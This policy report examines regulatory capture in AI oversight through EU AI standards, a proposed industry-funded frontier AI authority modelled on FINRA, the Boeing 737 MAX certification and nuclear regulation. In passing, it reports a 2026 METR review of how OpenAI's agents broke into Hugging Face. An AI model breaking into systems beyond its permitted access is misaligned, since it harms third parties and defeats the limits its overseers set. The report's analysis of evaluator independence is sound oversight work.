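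The final code contains demands that could inconvenience a developer. One commitment requires the developer to decide who oversees, owns, monitors and checks serious risks, and to give those people enough money, information and computing power. But the wording left room for argument, which may benefit a company even if it could not control the first draft. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses what the commitment means, because companies needed more clarity about how to divide those responsibilities.

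The code also depended on the Commission, which chose the drafters and could have appointed people who favoured weak rules if it had wanted them. This arrangement therefore reduces dependence on companies partly by giving officials more influence.

### Which safeguards work

EU law requires the standards bodies to encourage participation by small firms, consumers, workers and environmental groups, but it sets no quota for JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory proposed rules on balance, disclosure and conflicts of interest like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission objected that a ban on conflicts of interest would exclude AI providers and their expertise. That is a fair objection to a ban but not to disclosure, since a consultant could name a client and keep working on the standard.

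Even the Commission cannot currently readily see who employs the experts writing the standards. Its officials have access to the committee's online platform, but it shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it held no official statistics on participants' backgrounds. Balance is hard to enforce without that information.

The EU funds some groups that would otherwise struggle to attend. Each year it gives an average of €1.37 million to ANEC, which represents consumers, €366,000 to ETUC, which represents trade unions, €1.65 million to a group for small businesses, and €833,000 to an environmental group. The total of about €4.2 million has to cover standards of every kind, from machinery to AI.

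This money has helped the small-business group to lead the JTC 21 working group on risk and quality management, and ETUC to lead the task group on inclusiveness. But these organisations have no vote on the final text. National standards bodies vote, and companies are well represented on their committees too. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half of the seats on the French, British and Dutch AI committees, and that only two of the 89 British members came from civil society.

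Anyone in a participating country can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, even without belonging to a standards body. These comments can get a bad sentence corrected, but they come after the drafting group has chosen the structure and the measures. The public also cannot read the minutes to learn which alternatives the group rejected. CEN and CENELEC told the Ombudsman's inquiry that they had done more than usual to inform the public, with a website and a newsletter that had about 500 subscribers.

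The Commission defends keeping the working papers secret, arguing that drafts are not yet law and that releasing the papers would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, was not satisfied and asked in April 2026 what legal means the Commission had to require more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. On 27 November she formally asked the Commission to improve transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). She cannot force it to comply.

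Final approval by the Commission has the best record, because it kept ISO/IEC 42001 from becoming the legal standard. Seven officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and about a dozen reviewed all its drafts in February 2025. The Commission also decided to assess the finished standards itself. It had used the consultancy EY for earlier standards, but EY has people on JTC 21.

The Commission can refuse a standard that fails to meet the law, but it says it may not interfere with the technical content of one that does. If two tests for bias would both satisfy the Act and the committee picks the weaker, the Commission has no grounds to insist on the stronger. Refusing a standard also becomes harder as a deadline approaches, because companies would be left without one to follow. The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" in that case. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so,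 although it said it would reconsider if the finished standards fell short.

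## The proposed industry-funded authority for frontier AI

The proposed standards authority's most important tie to the AI industry would be funding, because AI companies would pay the body that judges their models. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning the authority and already discussing who should run it. No American law requires these companies to show the authority an unreleased model.

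The model for the proposed authority is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry pays to make and enforce rules for its members, often under a public supervisor. FINRA's supervisor is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets.

### How FINRA works

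FINRA is a private non-profit company, but federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join it. It has more than 3,000 member firms. FINRA writes rules for them, inspects them and punishes those that break the rules. The SEC must approve most of the rules, and it can inspect FINRA and overturn its penalties on appeal.

FINRA's members pay fees that depend on their revenue, staff and trading. FINRA takes in more than $1 billion a year, mostly from the industry. That is over 100 times the budget of the American AI center. A broker that dislikes a finding can't stop paying unless it leaves the business.

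FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and can bar a person from the industry for life. In 2021 it ordered Robinhood, a share-trading app, to pay about $70 million, its largest penalty at the time. FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July 2026 article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

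The evidence on how well this works is mixed. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019). About 7% had a record of misconduct, and past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those found another in the industry within a year. So FINRA allowed many people to stay in the business who went on to do more harm. However, the misconduct figures include settled customer complaints, not all of which prove wrongdoing. The researchers could do the study only because FINRA publishes brokers' records, which is more than the American AI center now does with its test results.

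FINRA has also missed large frauds. Its own 2009 review found that its predecessor had received credible warnings from at least five sources about Allen Stanford, who ran a $7 billion fraud. The SEC, which supervises FINRA, did no better, even though its examiners in Texas had suspected Stanford since 1997. Public supervision therefore doesn't guarantee that a self-regulator will do its job.

### What Hassabis proposed

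Demis Hassabis published his plan for a Frontier AI Standards Body on 14 July 2026, when he was chief executive of Google DeepMind. He has since become its chair and given up running Google's AI work, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

Companies would submit their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but once the process had been shown to work, it would be required for deploying a model in the United States. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that the body could also slow the industry down if necessary.

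A board of independent technical experts would review the models under federal supervision. The authority would develop its tests with government agencies and national laboratories. Hassabis wrote that the funding would have to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", because good testers and large-scale computing are expensive.

The voluntary phase is the weak point, because a strict examiner might drive companies away before the process had proved itself. The body would therefore have a reason to be lenient, to keep them participating, in the years when it was establishing its practices. Somebody would also have to decide when the trial had succeeded, and the companies would have an interest in that decision.

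If the plan did reach its second phase, a company that refused a test could not release its model in the country. Neither the British nor the American institute has that power, and it would make the body a regulator in practice.

### The version in the White House

The Trump administration was considering a similar plan by 17 July. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop it, and the new agency would report to the SEC, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. The report's anonymous sources said that both Wall Street and Silicon Valley would get a larger role in setting safety standards. The banks wanted protection from AI-assisted hacking, while the AI companies wanted predictable rules after the government's sudden restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

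Much was still undecided, including who would pay and what the SEC would do. The SEC was an odd choice of supervisor because its staff know how to protect investors, but that work doesn't prepare them to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

Microsoft's Satya Nadella, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk all praised Hassabis's plan. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new AI regulation, and a draft executive order stalled. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. 李 gives this account in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that summarises reporting by The Information.

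### The authority the companies are planning

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's idea (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

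No established news outlet had reported a launch by 4 December 2026. The terms are also mostly unknown. According to 李, the working group had four main jobs in mind:

- to support outside testing of models before release
- to set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- to spell out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made
- to accredit independent auditors

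The group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. Some members thought the American center lacked the resources to keep up and wanted the authority to add more tests, but nobody had settled how the two would divide the work. Stan (2026) points out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies also had not set out what would happen to a member that broke the rules.

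The authority would also decide which models count as frontier models. Meta and many developers of open models would probably avoid the first round of assessments, but the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. His charge looks weak while the rules bind only the companies that wrote them, but it would be much stronger if Congress or large customers required the authority's approval, because three companies would then have set the conditions for everyone else to enter the market.

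### The White House accord

In September 2026, while the authority was still only a proposal, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies are Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI business. Meta's Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Huang had earlier opposed stronger measures.

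Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check those controls, have an outside auditor assess them, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the whole system. The accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method, and the companies will work out standards together at regular meetings (Business Standard's *US AI accord*).

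Each company can choose its own auditor, who needs no government licence. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts this as an advantage because licensing can be slow and rigid. It also argues that audits could find faults before anyone gets hurt and would help a court tell recklessness from an honest accident. The accord may have some legal force, since the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, might be able to punish a company that broke a public promise. But the Cato Institute notes that the accord does not specify who decides whether controls are "robust", or whether a good audit protects a company from prosecution.

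On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A company could therefore choose its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards the auditor will check.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this kind of arrangement a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain from a rule requiring accreditation. The question is still fair, and the planned authority might address it by accrediting auditors. But AI companies would then pay both the auditors and the authority that accredited them.

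| Arrangement | Who pays | Public supervisor | Who chooses the examiner | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Brokers, through compulsory fees | SEC | FINRA | It cannot trade for the public |
| Hassabis's plan | Mostly the AI industry | Federal government | The new body | Nothing at first; later it cannot release the model in the US |
| Authority planned in September | The AI industry, if it follows FINRA | None | Undecided | Not set out |
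| White House accord | Each company pays its own auditor | None named | The company | Possible action by the Federal Trade Commission if it had signed |

### What happened when borrowers paid for ratings

Nguyen and colleagues think the closest precedent for companies paying their own evaluators is credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors rely on the ratings, but the borrower chooses and pays the agency, and can go to another if one is strict.

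Moody's, one of the largest credit rating agencies, gave its top rating to thousands of mortgage securities in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The downgrades do not prove that the fees were to blame, because the agencies also used poor models of the housing market and could have made the same mistake if investors had paid for the ratings.

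An older case better isolates the effect of who pays. In the early 1970s Moody's charged issuers for ratings, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) still charged investors. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012). Moody's ratings were higher on average until S&P also began to charge issuers in 1974. S&P's ratings then rose to match. The rise was mainly in bonds where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, such as those expected to bring in higher fees. A change in S&P's opinion of bonds in general would not easily explain that pattern.

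The comparison with rating agencies fits the White House accord better than it fits FINRA. Under the accord, a developer can replace an auditor who is too strict, just as an issuer could change agencies, whereas a broker cannot choose a more lenient alternative to FINRA. An AI authority that collected compulsory fees, pooled them and spent them as it saw fit would avoid much of the problem with the rating agencies.

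But an AI authority would have very few payers. FINRA could lose almost any one of its members and keep operating. If three AI companies paid equal shares and one withdrew after an unfavorable report, the authority would lose a third of its income. Even a company that never threatened to withdraw would have influence, because the staff could work out how much income the authority would lose if it did.

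### Who counts as a member of the public

A majority of public members on the board protects the public only if those members stay independent. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which the public members' own interests change until the board no longer puts the public first.

Suppose a board has seven public members and six from industry. If one public member becomes a paid adviser to an AI company, people with industry ties have a majority of seven to six, even though the list of members is unchanged and nobody has broken the rule on seats.

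AI makes the problem worse because so many of the qualified people already have ties to the industry. For the authority's leading posts, the working group reportedly discussed people including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; and David Friedberg, a venture capitalist. Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser, both advised the American center and sat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to 李, so he could plausibly count as a public expert or as an industry insider. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list, so the list is better evidence of a shortage of unconnected experts than of who will run the authority.

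FINRA's seat rule alone would not be enough, but the authority could reduce the drift by defining "public" by a person's current and recent financial interests, publishing those interests every year, and removing anyone who no longer qualified.

### A self-regulator with nobody above it

The companies can model their authority on FINRA, but only Congress can give it FINRA's legal status. Brokers obey FINRA because the law requires them to belong to it. Without such a law, the planned authority could at most hold its members to a contract, and they could presumably leave. No outside body would approve its rules, hear complaints that a test was too weak, or step in if it stopped publishing.

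A private body would also lack some of the knowledge it needs. In its June 2026 policy paper *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which called for a stronger American center, OpenAI wrote that the federal government has capabilities "no private company can replicate", including classified intelligence and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence. Without federal support, an authority would have trouble testing for the dangers that worry governments most.

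Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator controlled by the White House. The American center's experience in 2026 supports his worry, since the White House reportedly removed its director and stopped its reports. The SEC's structure offers some protection against such control, because its five commissioners serve fixed terms and Congress wrote its powers into law, although presidents have recently tried to bring such commissions under closer control. But protecting the authority from the president would not make it independent of the companies.

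### The case for industry money

Defenders of the idea can argue first that the authority could be set up quickly. The companies hoped to have it running within months, while Congress had still not passed a law on testing by late November 2026, three years after the American institute began. Using a flawed examiner soon may catch more dangerous models than waiting for a perfect one.

Another advantage of the proposed authority is that an industry levy could pay for computing power and for salaries that keep testers from leaving. The American center gets far less in a year than the companies it examines can spend on a single model. Those companies also have much of the expertise and could lend staff to build the tests.

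The companies also have some reason to want a rigorous examiner. If one developer's model causes a disaster, the public and Congress may turn against all of them, so each has an interest in its rivals' safety. The American nuclear industry set up its own inspection body partly for this reason, though it also answered to a federal regulator. This motive is strongest for large, highly publicized accidents and much weaker for harms that a company can hide or that all the companies cause. No company gains by exposing a harmful practice it shares with the others.

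These arguments justify taking the industry's money, but they do not justify letting the industry decide how to spend it. A compulsory levy would fund the same computers and salaries as voluntary gifts.

### Separating the money from the standards

Nguyen and colleagues offer a way to use industry money while limiting its influence. Two of them have relevant experience in government, since Vinh Nguyen was chief AI officer at the National Security Agency and Elham Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST. They would divide the work into three parts:

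1. People who take no money from AI companies would write the standards that define what "safe" and "tested" mean.
2. The companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that produces AI benchmarks.
3. Institutions with a record of public service would carry out the tests. RAND, a research organisation that does classified work, might cooperate with the Center for Democracy & Technology, which defends civil rights.

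This would address industry's role in choosing tests, which gave companies so much influence over European standards. An AI company could pay for a better measuring instrument without deciding what level of danger is acceptable. But testers tend to measure what their tools measure well, so a company that paid for the tools might still influence which risks got attention. Neutral funding is also scarce, because some of the foundations most interested in AI safety got their wealth from technology companies.

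The proposal's other main idea is to tie funding to model access. A company would commit to providing both for several years in a single agreement, including access to models that it uses internally and has not released. It could not then quietly withdraw one while continuing the other. A developer that disliked a report would have to break the whole agreement, which the public would notice. The risk of a developer withdrawing its support over a report would return whenever the agreement came up for renewal, so the length of the term matters a great deal.

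The proposal also calls for examiners to admit how uncertain the science is by describing their early results as provisional. The body would certify a company's processes and monitoring, because a certificate for one version of a model can be out of date after the next update. That is sensible, but a company can follow a good process and still release a dangerous model, which critics of the European standards also point out.

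### Refusing the money does not open the door

Some private evaluators avoid the funding problem by refusing payment. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, took no money from OpenAI for its 2026 review of how the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI could not threaten to withhold a fee. But OpenAI held the evidence of what its agents had done, and METR needed its cooperation to examine it. Nguyen and colleagues describe this dependence as normal. Companies grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time, and evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements to get it.

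A publicly funded program in New York State has the same problem. In November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul launched an AI testing program at Binghamton University that will draw on more than 80 scientists and the state's computing project. The program can study only what AI companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. From January 2027 the state's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The act will give the scientists more information, but not access to unreleased models.

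Australia plans to legally require frontier AI companies operating in the country to allow independent evaluation of their models. The government announced the plan on 10 November 2026, according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Piper Alderman. A new regulator would enforce the rules with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. A developer could not then lawfully refuse an evaluator access because it had published an unwelcome finding. The government has not yet published a draft law or said when it would take effect or which companies it would cover.

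## Aviation: Boeing staff certifying Boeing aircraft

When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, Boeing's own employees had made many of the official findings that the aircraft met the safety rules. This reliance on Boeing's staff was the most damaging tie between the agency and the company. The FAA was otherwise fairly independent of Boeing. Congress sets its budget, the president nominates its head, and manufacturers must show it their designs to sell aircraft in the United States.

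For more than 50 years, the FAA has used delegated certification, in which a regulator lets a manufacturer's staff make official findings of compliance. Aviation regulators in other countries do the same. The fullest account of how this worked at Boeing is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews.

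### How Boeing approves part of its own work

A new design goes through roughly these steps:

1. Boeing applies for approval and submits certification plans, which set out how it will show that the aircraft meets each rule.
2. The FAA decides which plans and findings to keep for itself and which to hand to an authorised unit inside Boeing.
3. Boeing's engineers run the tests and write the safety analyses.
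4. Members of the authorised unit check the delegated items and approve them on the FAA's behalf. FAA engineers check the rest.
5. The FAA reviews some of the unit's work, choosing what to look at according to risk, and then issues a type certificate, which approves the design.

The FAA was supposed to delegate certification of well-understood or low-risk designs and stay directly involved in anything new or critical to safety. In practice it delegated most of the work. According to FAA data, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018.

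Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members. They were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing employed, paid and supervised them. Manufacturers had also paid many of the engineers who represented the FAA under the older system, but the FAA appointed those engineers individually, and each had a contact at the agency. In October 2005 the FAA issued a rule that let it authorise whole organisations instead. Boeing received its authorisation in 2009, and from then on it appointed and managed the members.

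The new system also put Boeing's managers between the unit's members and the FAA's engineers, partly because the FAA's engineers had been getting too many inquiries. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that the old representatives knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would. "That check is no longer there", the engineer said. Boeing paid its engineers under both systems, but under the new one it also controlled their appointment to the unit, which removed a reason for them to please the FAA.

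The FAA office that oversaw this unit had between 42 and 45 staff. By one count, 24 of them were engineers, including only six senior engineers, so the unit had more than 60 members for every FAA engineer.

### How MCAS became more powerful

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. In some steep manoeuvres the nose tended to pitch up, and the pilot's control column did not resist as smoothly as the rules required. Boeing first tried small metal vanes on the wings, but they did not work well enough, so it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

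The original version of MCAS worked only at high speeds and in conditions that airline passengers rarely meet, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also act repeatedly, and it relied on one sensor at a time although the aircraft had two. Boeing had been more careful with a version for an Air Force tanker, which used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation.

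Boeing employees had noticed the dangers. In a simulator in 2012, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated unexpectedly, compared with the roughly four seconds Boeing considered typical, and found the result "catastrophic". In December 2015 a member of the authorised unit asked whether a single faulty sensor could mislead MCAS, and in 2016 a member questioned its ability to activate repeatedly. Colleagues dismissed the concerns or made small adjustments. None of this reached the FAA, and no specific rule required the unit's members to report it.

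### What the FAA was told

Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training. In 2013 a group of its employees decided to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. They feared that calling it new might have a "greater certification and training impact". A member of the authorised unit, whose job was to represent the FAA, agreed to the plan.

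Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. It told the committee that it had repeatedly named the system to the FAA and described it as new, and that it had explained the system's extension to lower speeds. The committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA some of this information, and FAA test pilots knew of the redesign because it affected tests they took part in. But the pilots did not tell other FAA offices, and Boeing did not update the certification plans. The office that oversaw Boeing learned of the redesign only after the first crash.

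The events of 30 March 2016 show how this could happen. That morning, two senior Boeing managers approved the more powerful MCAS. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who had not heard about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about the redesign. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud the following year.

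Meanwhile, the FAA was delegating more of the certification to Boeing. It had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans (about a third) in 2013 and 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016.

The FAA at first kept the authority to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it delegated approval of the one on the stabiliser to Boeing's unit. In January 2017 it rejected the other, on the flight-control computer, because some of the information needed correcting. At the same time, it delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing's unit. The FAA certified the aircraft two months later.

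On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA began its first detailed analysis of MCAS in January 2019, nearly two years after approving the aircraft. On 10 March false sensor readings set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed another 157 people. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after every other aviation authority had.

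### Was it capture?

The committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, and attributed the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But an international group of aviation authorities and the Transportation Department's inspector general also found that the FAA had received only fragmented or limited information about MCAS.

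MCAS is better evidence of ignorance than of capture, since most of the FAA's specialists did not know enough to object. The committee had stronger evidence of capture in two other decisions, about the rudder cables on the 737 MAX and lightning protection on Boeing's 787. In both, FAA specialists knew enough to raise safety concerns, but senior FAA managers overruled them. The committee saw this as support for Boeing's business interests. The managers may have sincerely found Boeing's arguments more reasonable, which would be cultural capture.

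Boeing's authorised unit was under pressure too. In November 2016, at the height of the MAX certification, Boeing surveyed the unit's members about undue pressure, and more than 520 took part. Of those who responded, 39% said they had experienced it, most of them more than once. Perhaps more importantly, 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

These percentages may overstate the problem, because people with a complaint are more likely to answer a survey, and the committee calls the same answers "undue pressure" in one place and "potential" undue pressure in another. Even so, 39% of 520 is about 200 people, which would be about 13% of those checking Boeing's aircraft for the government even if nobody else in the unit had felt any pressure. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, pointed out that 97% understood how to report undue pressure, but knowing the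 procedure does little for an engineer who is afraid to use it.

Two official reviews were less critical. In January 2020, a special committee appointed by the transportation secretary judged the FAA's certification system effective and wanted to improve delegation rather than end it. The committee also found that communication had sometimes been fragmented and that nobody had been required to assess the risks of the whole aircraft together. The FAA's own unfinished draft review of MCAS found gaps in the information Boeing had supplied but no breach of the rules. If that is right, Boeing could comply without disclosing the ten-second test, which is a good argument for changing the rules.

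### The cost of doing without Boeing's staff

The FAA's main defence of delegation is that it could not do all the work itself. Daniel Elwell, its acting head, told a Senate hearing in March 2019 that doing so would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The FAA's whole aviation safety organisation had 7,147 people when it ran a staff survey that winter, so those hires would have more than doubled its size.

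Defenders can also point to the safety record. American airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year from 2010 to 2018 with one passenger death, so delegation is compatible with very safe flying. But the FAA had approved many of the aircraft they flew long before Boeing began appointing its own certification staff, so the record does not show whether that change was wise.

Elwell's figures are a good argument against abolishing delegation, but preventing the MCAS failure did not require abolishing it. The FAA could have kept responsibility for the two safety analyses that covered MCAS, and it could have hired more people to oversee Boeing. At Elwell's average of $180,000 per employee, 100 more engineers would cost $18 million and give the Boeing office about five times as many engineers as it had. Finding them would be harder than paying for them, because the office needed experienced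 people and some of its existing staff were new to the work.

Delegation can make that shortage worse. The international review found that the FAA engineers assigned to the 737 MAX might have lacked the technical insight to judge whether it complied, because they had not been involved enough. Engineers who rarely make compliance findings have less chance to learn to recognize bad ones. The agency then depends more on the manufacturer's staff and has a stronger reason to delegate the next project.

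The MCAS case is a warning for governments that want to give AI testers legal powers. Unlike the British and American institutes, the FAA had the power to demand more information about MCAS and refuse to approve the aircraft. But the officials who needed to ask did not know that the design had changed. The EU AI Office could have the same problem if it accepted developers' summaries of their own tests.

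### The 2020 law

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can alter an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilot, which describes MCAS exactly. It also lets the FAA penalise managers who interfere with members of an authorised unit. The relationship between the members, their employer and the FAA changed as follows:

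| | Before the 2005 rule | Under the 2005 rule | Under the 2020 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the person checking Boeing's work | Boeing, as employer or client | Boeing | Boeing |
| Who appoints that person | The FAA | Boeing | Boeing, with the FAA's approval |
| Contact with the FAA | Regular contact with an FAA official | Mostly through Boeing's managers | Direct, with FAA advisers assigned to the unit |

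The law therefore reversed much of the 2005 change, but Boeing still paid the people who checked its aircraft. The law also ordered an outside review of Boeing's safety culture and its authorised unit. An expert panel began work in March 2023, read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, and conducted over 250 interviews. The FAA published the findings in February 2024 as *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*.

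The panel found that Boeing had reorganised the management of its unit, which left fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still punish a member through salary decisions or the ranking that determines who is furloughed first. The panel thought this affected how well members could do their work for the FAA. Koenig (2024) reported for the Associated Press that employees who checked the company's planes questioned whether they could raise problems without retaliation. Isidore and Wallace (2024) reported in *FAA finds aircraft maker's culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation* that the panel also found no "objective evidence of a foundational commitment to safety" to match Boeing's claims.

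An opportunity to retaliate doesn't prove that anyone did, but it can make engineers more careful about what they report, even if they have never seen a colleague punished. According to remarks released by the Office of Senator Cantwell for a Senate hearing in April 2024, interference was still occurring.

The panel gave Boeing six months to produce a plan for carrying out its recommendations, and the FAA cut this to 90 days. The FAA accepted all 53 recommendations in its statement *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), which was updated that September. Of these, 44 applied only to Boeing, seven only to the FAA, and two to both.

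### The door plug and the return of some powers

The FAA's review panel had almost finished its work when another 737 MAX had an accident. On 5 January 2024, an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 lost a door plug, which fills an unused exit, in flight (AviationPros, *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in 'Boeing's Safety Journey'*, 2024). Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug for a repair and closed it without the four bolts that held it in place.

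This was a fault in building one aircraft, not in approving the design, so it is weak evidence about whether the 2020 law had improved design approvals. It is stronger evidence that the FAA supervised the factory poorly. The safety board concluded in 2025 that the FAA's failure to deal effectively with Boeing's repeated production problems contributed to the accident.

The clearest changes in Boeing's delegated powers have also been at the factory. Each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Boeing's unit used to issue these certificates, but the FAA resumed issuing them itself for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. After the door plug came off, the FAA also capped 737 MAX production at 38 aircraft a month.

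The FAA began to loosen these controls in 2025. It renewed Boeing's overall authorisation for three years from June. From the end of September it let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft again, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. In October it raised the production limit to 42 a month.

Alternating weeks between FAA and Boeing inspectors could give the FAA a check that it lacked with MCAS. Both groups inspect aircraft from the same production lines, so they should find about the same number of faults over time. If Boeing's inspectors consistently found fewer, the FAA would have evidence that they were too lenient or less thorough, and it could take the work back before an accident.

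## Nuclear power: separating the promoter from the regulator

The power to appoint and remove their leaders weakened nuclear regulators more than any other tie. Until 1975 in the United States and 2012 in Japan, the officials responsible for reactor safety answered to people whose job was to expand nuclear power. Both governments then gave the two jobs to separate bodies. But in 2025 President Trump, who wants many more reactors, fired a member of the American safety commission.

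In other respects, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has looser ties to industry than the AI institutes do. It keeps inspectors at every nuclear power plant and can shut a plant down, so it doesn't depend on operators' goodwill for access to reactors. Operators pay most of its costs, but the fees are compulsory and Congress sets its budget.

### One commission with two jobs

A 1954 law allowed private companies to own reactors and required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage the new industry and to keep it safe. Combining these roles made some sense at first, because there was little industry to regulate and the AEC employed most of the people who understood reactors. But it also gave the commissioners a reason to dislike bad news about safety, since such news could slow the growth of the industry they were supposed to encourage.

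In 1965 the AEC was updating the estimate it had published in 1957 of the harm a severe reactor accident could do. The new figures were worse, largely because newer reactors were bigger. The AEC did not release the update until 1973, after critics threatened to sue. By then it had also held long public hearings on the emergency systems that flood an overheating reactor with water. Some of its own experts expressed doubt at the hearings that these systems would work as well as the AEC assumed.

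Congress abolished the AEC in October 1974, partly out of concern for safety. After the 1973 oil embargo, the government also wanted an agency to develop every kind of energy, and some supporters of nuclear power hoped a separate regulator would license plants faster. The AEC's research and promotion went to a new agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Its regulatory staff went to the NRC, which opened in January 1975.

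The NRC received a good deal in law that the AI institutes lack:

- five commissioners, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent for staggered five-year terms, with no more than three from one party
- protection for those commissioners against removal, except for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance
- the AEC's powers to license, inspect and close reactors
- a research office of its own, so that it would not have to rely on the promoter's experiments
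- a right to hear about defects, since a company director who learns of a serious one must report it or risk a fine

A similar duty at Boeing might have brought the warnings about MCAS to the FAA.

### What the split left unchanged

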